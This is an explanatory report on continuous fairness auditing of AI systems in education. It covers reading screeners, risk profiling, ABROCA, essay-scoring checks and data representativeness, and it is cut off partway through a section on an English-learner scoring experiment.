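# Continuous Fairness Auditing of Multi-Component AI Systems, with Education as the Worked Domain

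## What fairness auditing of a many-part AI system involves

A fairness audit is a structured check of whether a system treats groups of people, or similar individuals, differently without good reason. The auditor records the evidence so that others can inspect it. Galdón-Clavell notes in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public job agency in Barcelona, that auditors began with single technical artefacts. They took one model and compared its performance across demographic groups. Many systems in daily use, however, are chains of parts, and in a school the last part is usually a teacher. An audit of such a chain has to cover each part, the connections between parts, and what people do with the result. Parts and people also change, so auditors have reason to repeat the audit.

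### A reading exercise, from recording to report

Reading Progress is a free tool in Microsoft Teams that helps teachers track how fluently children read aloud. Microsoft's *Getting started with Reading Progress in Teams* sets out the steps. The teacher assigns a passage, and the child submits a recording of themselves reading it. If the teacher switches on Auto-detect, software estimates which words the child mispronounced, skipped or added, and marks them on the passage. The tool converts the marks into an accuracy rate and correct words per minute. The teacher can play the recording and overrule any mark, which recalculates the figures. Once the teacher returns the work, the results are added to a dashboard called Insights. Teachers can also set different passages for different groups of children, so a low accuracy rate may well determine what a child reads next.

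Suppose a child reads every word correctly, but in an accent that the speech software handles badly. Microsoft warns that its pronunciation detection "may not recognize accents and dialects well" and advises teachers to correct the marks by hand, but a teacher with thirty recordings to check may not replay this one. Although every later component works as its designers intended, the false errors lower the accuracy rate on the dashboard, and the child gets an easier passage as a result.

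Outsiders cannot look much further into that product. Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues (2026), in *KIRA*, report that the makers of commercial reading assessments, including Microsoft, have not disclosed their recognition models, training methods or benchmark results. KIRA itself is a prototype reading screener from the University of California, Berkeley, and the paper describes its components. A quality gate rejects unusable recordings, and a voice detector finds the speech in the rest. One recogniser transcribes words, and a matching rule compares the transcript with the passage. A second recogniser transcribes phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Another rule leaves a word out of the phoneme analysis if the recogniser decoded some of its expected sounds but fewer than 60%, so that poor audio is not counted as a reading error. A web page shows the teacher the passage as a coloured grid,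 and an optional language model writes a plain-language summary.

Several of these parts are not trained models, but they can still affect fairness. In KIRA's single-word task, the child reads from a list of 170 common words, and the list gives only one accepted pronunciation for 165 of them. A child whose dialect uses a different vowel in one of those 165 words could lose credit because of the list.

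In Dong and colleagues' tests of the two recognisers, further training on children's speech cut the word error rate from 13.88% to 8.84% and the phoneme error rate from 41.66% to 23.00%. The researchers give no results by group of children, and they leave classroom trials and a comparison of the system's reports with clinicians' reports to future work. Error rates averaged over all children cannot show whether children who read equally well get equally good reports. Checking that would require an end-to-end test, which examines the final outcome of the whole chain.

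### Two meanings of "pipeline"

Researchers use "pipeline" in two senses. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) use it to mean the steps by which people build and run a model. Developers first judge whether a model is worth having and turn a real problem into something to predict. They then collect and prepare data, and train, test, deploy and monitor the model. A pupil's use of the finished product does not involve most of these steps.

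Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, consider a chain of decisions that each person passes through. Their main example is hiring, where an employer first decides whom to interview and then whom to hire from those interviewed. They call this a filtering pipeline because only those who get a yes at one step reach the next. The word "stage" is just as ambiguous. Galdón-Clavell divides the Barcelona agency's work into seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the handover of a shortlist, and staff repeat all seven for every vacancy.

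An auditor needs to distinguish a system's components from its stages. A component is one working part, such as a speech recogniser, a filter rule or a dashboard. A pipeline, in the sense that matters most for a running system, is the chain of components an input passes through before it affects a person. A stage is a phase in the system's life: data collection, model training or deployment. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) uses a similar division into measurement, model learning and action, where action includes whatever a teacher, a student or the software does with a prediction.

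Each component goes through its own stages of development. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) makes this point about compound decisions, in which each decision may have a full model-building process behind it. In KIRA, for example, the word recogniser came from Nvidia, and the Berkeley team retrained it using a set of 20,632 recordings of children, holding back 15% for testing. The voice detector came from another developer and the word list from an educational publisher. An auditor of KIRA would therefore fill in a grid, with components down one side and stages along the other. The repair depends on which cell contains the problem. If the training recordings include too few children with a certain accent, someone has to collect more and retrain the recogniser, whereas a problem in the word list only requires editing the list. Even if the auditor finds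 no problem in any cell, the whole system may still be unfair, since individually fair components can combine into an unfair system, as Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan stress in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020).

### Counting errors in two groups of children

Most fairness measures rely on counting, such as counting the children flagged by a screener, a short test that identifies those who may need extra help with reading. North Dakota requires its school districts to screen all enrolled children aged seven and under for dyslexia. According to a guide from Amira Learning, whose speech-based screener the state funds, a risk score above 33 in kindergarten, or above 36 from first to eighth grade, marks a child as significantly at risk. The score identifies children who may benefit from further evaluation and support, but it is not a diagnosis.

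In a hypothetical year group of 60 children, 40 speak English at home and 20 are still learning it. A specialist later assesses all 60 and finds that 15 need help. The counts below are also invented.

| | English at home (40 children) | Learning English (20 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Need help | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged and need help | 9 | 2 |
| Flagged but do not need help | 1 | 3 |
| Selection rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
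| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 1 of 30 (3%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Precision | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the screener flags, and here it is the same for both groups. The false negative rate is the share of children who need help that the screener misses. The false positive rate is the share of children who don't need help that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged children who need help. This screener's precision is 90% for one group and 40% for the other, so a teacher who acts on its flags will be right much less often about the second group.

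This difference is not visible in results for the whole year group. School screeners usually come with a sensitivity, which is one minus the false negative rate, and a specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. According to the National Center on Improving Literacy's *Understanding Literacy Screening*, one widely used American chart of screening tools gives its highest rating for a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 80%. Across all 60 children, the invented screener catches 11 of the 15 who need help (73%) and correctly identifies 41 of the other 45 as not needing it (91%). These figures would earn it the top rating, even though it misses three of the five English learners who need help.

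Group fairness means that a chosen rate is equal, or nearly so, across subgroups, so the result of an audit depends on which rate the auditor chooses. The screener is fair by selection rate because it selects the same share of both groups. Bower and colleagues start from equal opportunity, which requires that people who qualify have the same chance of a positive decision whatever their group. The screener fails this standard because a child who needs help has a 90% chance of being selected in one group and a 40% chance in the other.

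Vendors sometimes base fairness claims on selection rates. Amira Learning's *Amira Equity White Paper* reports that the company's screener flagged 26% fewer English learners in New Mexico than a keyboard-based test had in previous years, and offers this as proof of less bias. The screener may be less biased, but the drop alone doesn't prove it. Suppose the flags among the 20 English learners above fell from five to four. The selection rate would be 20% whether the screener had dropped one false alarm or missed one more child who needs help. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out which children needed help. The company also cites the test's reliability for English learners, but a test can give consistent scores and still miss the same children every time.

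Individual fairness means that a system treats similar individuals similarly, a definition Kizilcec and Lee take from a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It doesn't rely on group averages. If two children misread the same six words of a passage, the screener should flag both or neither, and a single mismatched pair is enough to raise a question. Deciding who counts as similar is hard. If one of the children is reading in a second language, the same six mistakes may not represent the same performance. Kizilcec and Lee observe that most definitions in practical use compare groups because of this difficulty.

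### When a difference is unfair

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whether or not it is unfair. In a changed version of the example, 8 of the 20 English learners need help, and the screener flags exactly those eight and exactly the right ten children in the other group. The selection rates are now 40% and 25%, which is a sizeable disparity, but most people would want to keep it because the screener made no errors.

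The greater need may itself have an unjust cause. Kizilcec and Lee consider it unfair if children from poor families score lower because they lack study resources, and especially unfair if the cause is bias in a teacher or a scoring algorithm. An audit of a scoring system can find such bias, but it can do little about the unfairness caused by a lack of resources beyond making sure that the system does not add to it.

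Numerical thresholds do not replace this judgement. Galdón-Clavell divides the selection rate of a protected group by that of the best-performing group and compares the result with 0.80, a figure from 1978 American employment guidelines. She treats a ratio below 0.80 as a benchmark for adverse impact, not a legal verdict. A ratio above 0.80 does not prove that a system is fair either. In the table the ratio is exactly 1.0, and the screener still fails most of the English learners who need it.

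It is harder to establish the cause of a gap between groups than to measure the gap. In an older study that *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) recounts, five commercial speech recognisers had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The same paper warns that in recordings from ordinary life, different groups say different words, in different styles, over different equipment, so an auditor cannot attribute the whole gap to their voices. The cause hardly matters to a child whose report lists errors the child did not make, but it matters to whoever has to fix the system, because improving the recogniser will not fix a problem with the microphone.

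### One audit or many

A one-off audit covers one version of a system, on one dataset, at one time. In a continuous audit, the auditor repeats the check on a schedule, on live data, or whenever a component or the population changes. The date of an audit can greatly affect its result. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 entries in the Barcelona records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The gap between men and women in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, so an audit of the first year alone would have reported a gap five times as large as the final one.

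The system can also change during an audit. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the American lender Upstart, which agreed in 2020 to let a civil rights law firm examine its lending model for racial discrimination. The investigators found a difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants and searched for a less discriminatory model. The search took so long that Upstart updated its model before they finished. A classroom system can change even without a software update, because a teacher using Reading Progress can adjust how strictly Auto-detect judges pronunciation, even while reviewing a child's work.

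Repetition is no cure for a badly chosen measure. Monthly checks of the selection rate would pass the screener in the table every month.

### The expert study behind the agenda

In education, the call for this broader, repeated kind of audit goes back to *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey and interview study by Fenu, Galici and Marras (2022). They emailed 2,175 researchers and practitioners, found through the 2021 proceedings of eight educational technology conferences and journal special issues on fairness. Of these, 136 completed at least one survey section beyond the background questions. Twenty-nine offered to talk further, and the team interviewed 28 of them for half an hour each.

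The response rate was low, at about 6%, and can't be calculated exactly because recipients could pass the survey on to colleagues. The researchers did not compare the people who answered with those who did not, and experts who already cared about fairness had more reason to reply. They also recruited through published papers, which reaches few pupils or schoolteachers. They attribute themes to "most" or "several" participants without giving counts. The study is therefore more useful for identifying needs that informed people see than for estimating how widely the field shares their views.

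Four of those needs shape the agenda. Most participants wanted fairness assessed continuously and at every stage, beginning with the aims of data collection. One thought developers should negotiate those aims with the people supplying the data. Most also wanted human-centred evaluation. One participant described combining statistical measures, expert review of the design and training data, and meetings with representatives of the most affected groups. Some thought software could do part of this, provided those groups stayed involved. A majority doubted that fairness measures from general AI research carry over to education, and asked for tools fitted to each application. Participants also wanted evaluators to look at long-term learning. For example, if an automatic hint helps a student answer the next question, the evaluator should also check whether the student goes on to do well in class.

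Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reported much of this in an earlier study of industry, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 more. Some interviewees worked on adaptive tutoring or automated essay scoring. One manager of adaptive learning technology said the team judged fairness by a system's effects on students and did not monitor individual models for it. Another interviewee, who worked on translation, wanted help in finding "the component where we mess up". Of the survey respondents who were asked, 49% said their team had already found possible fairness problems in its products, and most of the rest suspected problems they had not detected. This sample also leans towards motivated practitioners, because the researchers recruited through contacts and approached teams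 whose products had already drawn press coverage for bias.

The two groups of experts differ on remedies. The most common strategy among industry respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem was to collect more training data, which 73% had done. Several of the education experts in the study by Fenu and colleagues doubted that large-scale data collection would capture what matters, because they saw the causes of bias in education as complex and local.

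The education experts also disagreed about whether students should see fairness information. One argued against it because of stereotype threat, the finding in psychology that people may perform worse when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. A notice that a system is less accurate for students of a certain background could be such a reminder. Others held that students have a right to know how a system works and where it falls short, so they can discount its advice. Some participants said the amount of disclosure should depend on the stakes, and one contrasted a decision that a student must repeat a course with a small recommendation on a learning platform. On that view, a flag for dyslexia risk needs much more explanation than the choice of a child's next practice passage.

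## Setting up an audit: the system map, the groups and the measures

Much of a fairness audit's result depends on choices made before anyone calculates a rate. The auditor first lists the system's components with their suppliers and versions, marks where each one drops, scores or reroutes people, and states the harm to watch for at each of those points. The auditor then chooses the groups, followed by the measures, and finally sets every threshold in writing before looking at any results.

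### Drawing the map

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents lived at the address they had given. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in enough detail to map it. The process used no machine learning. A fixed rule turned three facts about each student into a risk score.

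| Component | What it did to students | Harm to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Student records | Supplied type of education, age and distance from the parents' address | A wrong or missing address changes the score |
| Scoring rule | Gave each student a score from 0 to 180 | Honest students score higher because they take vocational courses or live near their parents |
| Risk bands | Put scores of 60 and over into two "high risk" bands | Two nearly identical students fall on either side of the line |
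| "Unknown" band | Set aside students with a score of 0, for example because the distance was missing | Some students escape checks that others face |
| Analysts | Chose whom to investigate, following instructions based on the bands | An honest student faces an investigation |

The rule did not use ethnicity or migration background, but in 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule disproportionately disadvantages a protected group.

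The "unknown" band is easy to leave off a system map because the agency gave its cases low priority. In 2014 it held 34,050 of the 248,649 students, or about 14%. Holstege and colleagues excluded these students from their main analysis because the rule had made no prediction about them, which makes sense in an audit of the rule. An end-to-end test would have to include them, because a low chance of investigation is also an outcome.

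Suppliers matter more in schools, which buy most of their components. An auditor of KIRA, the Berkeley reading screener, would need to know whom to ask about the word recogniser and whom to ask about the word list. Versions matter because an upgrade can widen a disparity. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four knowledge-tracing models, which predict from a student's past answers whether the next answer will be correct. Adaptive learning systems use these predictions to choose what a student practises. On 15.9 million mathematics answers from the platform Eedi, the most accurate model also had the largest gap in performance between poorer pupils and the rest. If a supplier switched to that model, a map entry that reads only "knowledge-tracing model" would not show the change.

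The people entering the chain can change too. By 2019 only vocational students could get the Dutch grant, so Holstege and colleagues analysed 2014 and 2019 separately.

A useful statement of harm specifies who is harmed, which error causes it and what the consequence is. "Bias in the disengagement detector" is too vague to test. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a review of algorithmic bias in education published by the OECD, give the example of a model built to help teachers notice disengaged students, which a school then uses to assign participation grades. A false alarm takes a moment of the teacher's attention when the model is used as intended, but lowers a student's marks when it is used for grading. Porayska-Pomsta, Holmes and Nemorin (2024), in *The Ethics of AI in Education*, call this mismatch between intended and actual use deployment bias, and their table of bias types, sources and harms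 can help fill in the map's last column. Some of those harms are allocative, meaning that people lose an opportunity or resource. Others are representational, such as when a system portrays a group in a demeaning way, and these seldom appear in an error rate.

### Choosing the groups

Kizilcec and Lee argue that an auditor must name the groups in advance. One reason is that an auditor who tests many groups will probably find some differences by chance. Dang and colleagues ran 44 tests across models, datasets and groups. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of these would show a difference even if none existed, so they applied a correction for multiple tests. Before the correction, every model appeared to treat older and younger students at Britain's Open University differently, but none of those differences remained significant afterwards.

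Anti-discrimination law provides a starting list of characteristics, including sex, race, religion and disability. The list is too short for education, and parts of it are irrelevant to any given school. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have also found poorer predictions for rural students and students with family in the military. A district has reason to check students from military families if it is beside an army base, but probably not otherwise. Local knowledge also helps to interpret a category. An expert in Fenu and colleagues' study noted that ethnicity may stand in for an experience, such as feeling uncomfortable in class because of discrimination. Teachers may know about such experiences even when the database records only ethnicity.

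Most lists of groups to audit should include first language. Three of the four studies that Baker and colleagues found on it reported bias against non-native speakers, and all four involved tasks that depend on language. But a split between native and non-native speakers can be too coarse. Relative to human graders, the essay-scoring software for the Test of English as a Foreign Language rated native speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish lower than it rated students from other countries. An average over all non-native speakers could have hidden this difference.

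Researchers have studied disability much less. The review lists one American study, in which software that assessed spoken English was less accurate for people with a speech impairment, and one European study, in which course predictions were systematically inaccurate for students who declared a disability. Dang and colleagues found no significant disability gap in the Open University data, but the test set had only 327 disabled students and recorded disability only as yes or no. The result is therefore weak evidence about students with a particular disability, such as dyslexia.

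Schools rarely know what a family earns, so they use a substitute for income. Dang and colleagues used eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, extra funding that English schools receive for disadvantaged pupils. Four of five American studies in the OECD review found algorithms less effective for students from poorer backgrounds.

Groups also overlap. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) warns that people at the intersection of two groups may fare badly even when a system meets its fairness criteria for each group. Suppose that, among children who need help with reading, a screener misses 10% of girls and 30% of boys who speak English at home, and 30% of girls and 10% of boys who are learning English. If these four subgroups are the same size, the screener misses 20% of each sex and 20% of each language group. Comparing girls with boys, or one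 language group with the other, would therefore show no difference, although some children are three times as likely as others to be missed.

### Auditing without demographic records

Auditors often can't sort students into the chosen groups. In the Eedi data, 71% of students have no income label, and Dang and colleagues caution that the pattern of missing labels may be biased. Privacy rules add to the problem. Baker and colleagues describe American researchers who need parental consent only if they collect demographic data, which gives them a strong incentive not to collect it.

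A national statistics office can sometimes help by providing aggregate data. Statistics Netherlands told DUO how many students with each combination of education, age and distance had a non-European migration background, without identifying anyone. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups smaller than ten.

Holstege and colleagues also tried a method that requires no demographic data. Their software begins with all students in one cluster. It then repeatedly finds the cluster in which a chosen measure, here the high-risk flag, varies most and splits it into two sets of similar students. The researchers held back a fifth of the data to test whether the differences between clusters were real. For 2014 the software produced three clusters, in which DUO's rule had flagged 3%, 19% and 50% of students. The researchers estimated from the official statistics that 10%,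 17% and 41% of students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European migration background.

This success is less impressive than it looks, because the software clustered students by the same three facts that DUO's rule used, so the clusters were bound to follow the rule. Only the official statistics connected the clusters to migration background. Without such statistics, clustering can show an auditor which kinds of students to ask about, but someone with local knowledge has to work out who they are.

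### Measures for predicting risk

A dropout model usually gives each student a probability, and the college acts on everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more future dropouts but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (the share of future dropouts that the model flags) against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen dropout above a randomly chosen student who stays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

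Comparing the AUC of two groups can hide a disparity if their ROC curves cross. For example, each group's curve might consist of two straight lines. The first group's curve runs from the origin to the point where the model flags 60% of dropouts at a 20% false positive rate, then to the top right corner. The second group's curve turns instead at 80% of dropouts and a 40% false positive rate. Both areas are exactly 0.70, but if the college accepts false alarms for 20% of the students who would stay, the model finds 60% of the first group's dropouts and 40% of the second's.

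ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, keeps such differences from cancelling out. Josh Gardner and colleagues proposed it in 2019 for models that predict student outcomes. It adds up the vertical distance between the two curves, whichever is on top:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(x) − ROC₂(x)| dx

Here ROC₁(x) and ROC₂(x) are the true positive rates of the two groups at false positive rate x. For the two curves above, ABROCA is about 0.067, although the difference in AUC is zero.

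Taking the absolute value also biases ABROCA upward in finite samples, because random gaps between the two curves add to the total and cannot cancel out. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) measured this effect by simulating a model that performed equally well for two groups of equal size, with an AUC of 0.8 for each, so the true ABROCA was zero. The median result was 0.08 with 100 cases in the test set and still 0.03 with 1,000. The distribution was also skewed, with a long tail of high values. Both problems grew when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was rare, as is normal with ethnic minorities and with dropout. Intersectional groups in published studies often number in the hundreds, so their ABROCA values are especially hard to trust.

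An auditor therefore can't interpret a raw ABROCA without knowing what values chance alone would produce. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) found that no standard distribution fits ABROCA and proposed a randomisation test. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the students many times and recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the real one, the difference is statistically significant. Dang and colleagues did this for the Eedi data, where the ABROCA between poorer students and others ranged from 0.018 to 0.023. The data held more than a million predictions from nearly 6,800 students, and none of 200 shuffles reached those values, although they would be unremarkable in a test set of 1,000 cases.

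A small audit can just as easily miss a real gap. With 1,000 test cases, Borchers's test had the customary 80% chance of detecting a gap only when the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more, and unequal group sizes lowered that chance. A single school's finding of no significant ABROCA is therefore weak evidence that its model is fair.

Another practical limitation of ABROCA is that it compares groups at equal false positive rates. A college normally applies one cut-off to everyone, which can put the groups at different points on their ROC curves. In the Eedi data, poorer pupils and others differed in both true and false positive rates at a cut-off of 0.5, and the larger of the two gaps was about 9 percentage points for every model. Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA because it distinguishes between the four models, whereas the gap at one cut-off does not. That is a good reason to use ABROCA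 when choosing a model. For a system already in use, the error rates at the actual cut-off are closer to what students experience, so an auditor should report them alongside ABROCA.

### Measures for automated scoring

The usual check on essay-scoring software compares its marks with those of human raters. The standardised mean difference is the software's average mark for a group minus the raters' average for the same essays, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely marks spread. If raters give one group an average of 3.4 out of 6, the software gives it 3.1, and the standard deviation is 1, the result is −0.3. If the result is near zero for every other group, the software is harsher than the raters on this group alone.

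*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that this is typically the only comparison by group that anyone performs or publishes. It isn't enough, because software that gives a group's weak essays a mark too many and its strong essays a mark too few can have a difference of zero while getting every essay wrong. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) describes a widely used framework, published by Williamson and colleagues in 2012, that also covers how closely software and human marks correlate within each subgroup, how reliable the software's marks are, and how well they predict a second rater's marks or some outside result.

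For the agreement check, auditors often use quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For each group, they compare the kappa between two human raters with the kappa between a human rater and the software. If the two human raters also agree less on one group's essays, some of the software's lower agreement with humans on that group may be due to the essays or the marking scheme.

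Another refinement accounts for students' proficiency. Software may misjudge weak essays regardless of who wrote them, in which case a group with more weak essays will show a larger error. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses a conditional score difference, which measures how much of the gap between software and human marks is explained by students' demographics after controlling for essay quality. All these checks take human marks as the standard, so they cannot reveal a bias that the human raters share with the software.

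Results also depend on which essays the auditor includes. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), an evaluation of software for French language certificates, found no bias by first language, gender or task, but it used a set of essays on which raters strongly agreed. The result could be different for essays on which raters disagree.

A test question shows differential item functioning when students of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. To check for this, the auditor matches students across groups, commonly by total score, and compares their success on the question. For example, older American admissions tests assumed knowledge of polo and regattas (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021, *Beyond "Fairness"*). If 80% of wealthier students with a middling total answer a regatta question correctly, but only 55% of poorer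 students with the same total do, the question probably measures something besides reading. An auditor could use the same method to check each of the 170 words on KIRA's list for differences between children who speak different dialects.

*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests running the analysis twice, once with human marks and once with the software's. A difference that appears only with the software's marks points to the software, while one that appears with both points to the question or to something the raters share. The method can't detect a disadvantage that is equal across all questions, because it also lowers the total scores used for matching, so no single question stands out.

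### The four-fifths rule for selection

When a system picks students for a course or candidates for a shortlist, the auditor can compare selection rates between groups. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell applied the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The auditor can calculate this ratio without knowing who deserved selection, which is useful when outcomes are missing. DUO had established whether the grant was proper only for the 3,179 students its staff had reviewed. Partly for this reason, Holstege and colleagues compared the rates at which DUO's rule flagged students.

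The ratio is unstable when groups are small. If a school selects 10 of 40 children in one group and 4 of 20 in another, the ratio is 0.80. If it selects one fewer child from the second group, the ratio drops to 0.60.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts, which matters when the selection is harmful. In the three Dutch clusters, 97%, 81% and 50% of students avoided the high-risk flag. The middle cluster passes the four-fifths rule, since 81 divided by 97 is 0.84, but its students were six times as likely to be flagged as those in the first cluster (19% against 3%). For a harmful selection, an auditor should report the rates themselves along with any ratio.

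### When the measures conflict

An auditor who calculates several fairness measures will often get conflicting results, and sometimes the conflict is unavoidable. In the invented example below, a model predicts dropout for two groups of 1,000 students. The dropout rate is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, the model catches 80% of future dropouts and wrongly flags 10% of the other students.

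| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 77% | 47% |

The model has the same error rates in both groups, but its precision differs. A flag is right about three times in four in group A and less than half the time in group B. This is because 30% of students in group A drop out, compared with 10% in group B. The model flags 80% of future dropouts and 10% of other students, so a flag multiplies the odds of dropping out by eight. The odds rise from 30:70 to 240:70 in group A, but only from 10:90 to 80:90 in group B.

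Kizilcec and Lee call equal selection rates independence, equal error rates separation, and equal precision sufficiency. When dropout rates differ, no model can have both equal error rates and equal precision unless it raises no false alarms or catches nobody. Improving a model on one standard makes it worse on another. To raise group B's precision to 77% while still catching 80 dropouts, the model would have to cut its wrong flags in that group from 90 to about 23. Students who were going to stay would then be almost four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To equalise selection rates by adding flags, the college would have to flag 310 students in group B, at least 210 of whom would not have dropped out.

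Which standard should take priority depends on what happens after a student is flagged. Kizilcec and Lee contrast assigning a personal tutor with placing the student on academic probation. If the flag brings a tutor, the worst error is to miss a student who needs one, so the auditor should start with the false negative rate. The model passes, because it misses 20% of these students in each group. Its lower precision in group B means more tutoring for students who don't need it, which wastes their time and the college's money. The flag may also harm these students, because instructors can lower their expectations of a student labelled at risk.

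If the flag brings probation, wrong flags are the main harm. The false positive rates are equal, so students who would have stayed have the same risk of being wrongly flagged in both groups. But 53% of the students on probation in group B would not deserve it, and a college could reasonably decide that a flag should not automatically lead to a penalty. The selection rates also matter, because group A would bear nearly twice as many penalties as group B. Kizilcec and Lee consider equal selection rates more appropriate when the action harms people. But a college could equalise the selection rates by penalising more students in group B who were going to stay, so the auditor should check the false positive rate as well.

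Equal precision alone is a weak guarantee of fairness. Kizilcec and Lee point out that a model could flag every man and only a few women, with the same precision for both. If being flagged led to help, most of the women who needed it would get none.

### Fixing the thresholds first

After choosing the groups and measures, an auditor still has enough freedom to reach almost any conclusion. Dang and colleagues showed this with 166,875 pieces of coursework from the Open University. Their models predicted whether a student would succeed, so the researchers had to decide which marks counted as success. The official pass mark is 40, but nearly 96% of the work reaches it, which leaves few failures to analyse. The researchers chose 70 for their main audit and repeated the audit at 40 and 60.

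| Mark that counts as success | ABROCA between women and men, across four models | Significant before correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032 to 0.039 | Yes, for all four |
| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014 | No, for all four |
| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019 | Yes, for all four |

The result for students from deprived areas also changed. It was significant for all four models at a mark of 40 but not at 70. An auditor who tried all three marks and published only one could have chosen which finding to report.

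The auditor protects the audit by completing a dated plan before opening the results. The plan specifies which outcome counts as success, the cut-off at which the system acts, the comparison group, the smallest group worth reporting, the number of tests and how large a gap will trigger action. A statistical test can't decide that last point, because a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a very large dataset and a serious gap may not be in a small one. If the auditor later has good reason to change something, the report should give the result under both the old rule and the new one.

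### Do general fairness measures fit education?

Some of the doubts that experts expressed to Fenu and colleagues about general fairness measures are technical and have a technical answer. In educational data, answers are grouped within students, students within classrooms and classrooms within schools. Baker and colleagues complain that general audit toolkits treat all data points as interchangeable. Each pupil in the Eedi data supplied more than a hundred answers, so an auditor who shuffled the labels on individual answers would underestimate the differences that chance can produce. Dang and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the labels of whole students. Similarly, an auditor can resample whole classes when one teacher's class might account for a result.

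The measures are not entirely new to education. Researchers were studying whether admissions tests were fair to Black and white applicants in the 1960s, and Kizilcec and Lee match independence, separation and sufficiency to criteria that Richard Darlington published in 1971. Simple comparisons have also led to changes in scoring. After the evidence about Arabic, Hindi and Spanish speakers, the developer of the English test began sending an essay to a second human rater whenever the software and the first rater differed substantially.

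Madaio and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups leaves aside how a system defines ability, whether its prediction serves students at all, and whom it harms when it works as intended. Better statistics cannot resolve these questions. For example, a college could use a dropout model with identical error rates for every group to persuade struggling students to leave before they lower its completion figures. None of the measures above would detect this problem. One expert in the study by Fenu and colleagues similarly complained about peers who optimise a metric until they can declare an unfair outcome fair.

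The objection is a good reason not to treat a good result as proof of fairness, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring. The disparity in the Dutch grant checks went unnoticed for more than ten years, and documenting it required comparing flag rates with migration statistics. In the last column of the system map, the auditor therefore writes the measure that would reveal each harm. Where no measure would, as with the college that pushes students out, the auditor has to ask the students and staff.

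## Checking the data: collection, labels and missing records

Once the plan is fixed, the auditor can check the data before looking at any model. Training data and test data usually come from the same source, so a fault in one is normally in the other too, and a model can do well on the test by reproducing that fault. The auditor reviews the decisions behind the data in the order people made them: whom to record, what to predict, who would label the records and how to handle missing ones.

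### Who is in the records

The Education Longitudinal Study followed a nationally representative sample of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) used its data to predict which students would earn a bachelor's degree. The analysis included only students who had attended a four-year college, of whom about 66% were white and 10% Black. A model trained on these records may be a poor match for a particular college today, such as one where 40% of students are Black.

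To check for this, the auditor compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the system will serve, then counts the group's records. The data fails if the group's share is well below the real one, or if there are too few records to learn from or test on. Models from academic research are likely to fail the comparison of shares. Most of the experts Fenu and colleagues questioned said researchers tend to study the students at hand, who often do not represent the wider society. One added that most research looks at certain countries and is done in English.

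### An experiment with English learners' answers

The effect of an unrepresentative sample depends partly on its size. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. Students answered in a few words or sentences, and people scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. About 15% of the students were English learners.

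For each question, the researchers trained four versions of BERT, a language model from Google. They trained one on only English learners' answers, one on only other students' answers, one on the two groups in their natural proportions, and one on equal numbers of each. All four training sets for a question were the same size, so only the mix differed. They then tested every version on a natural mix of students.

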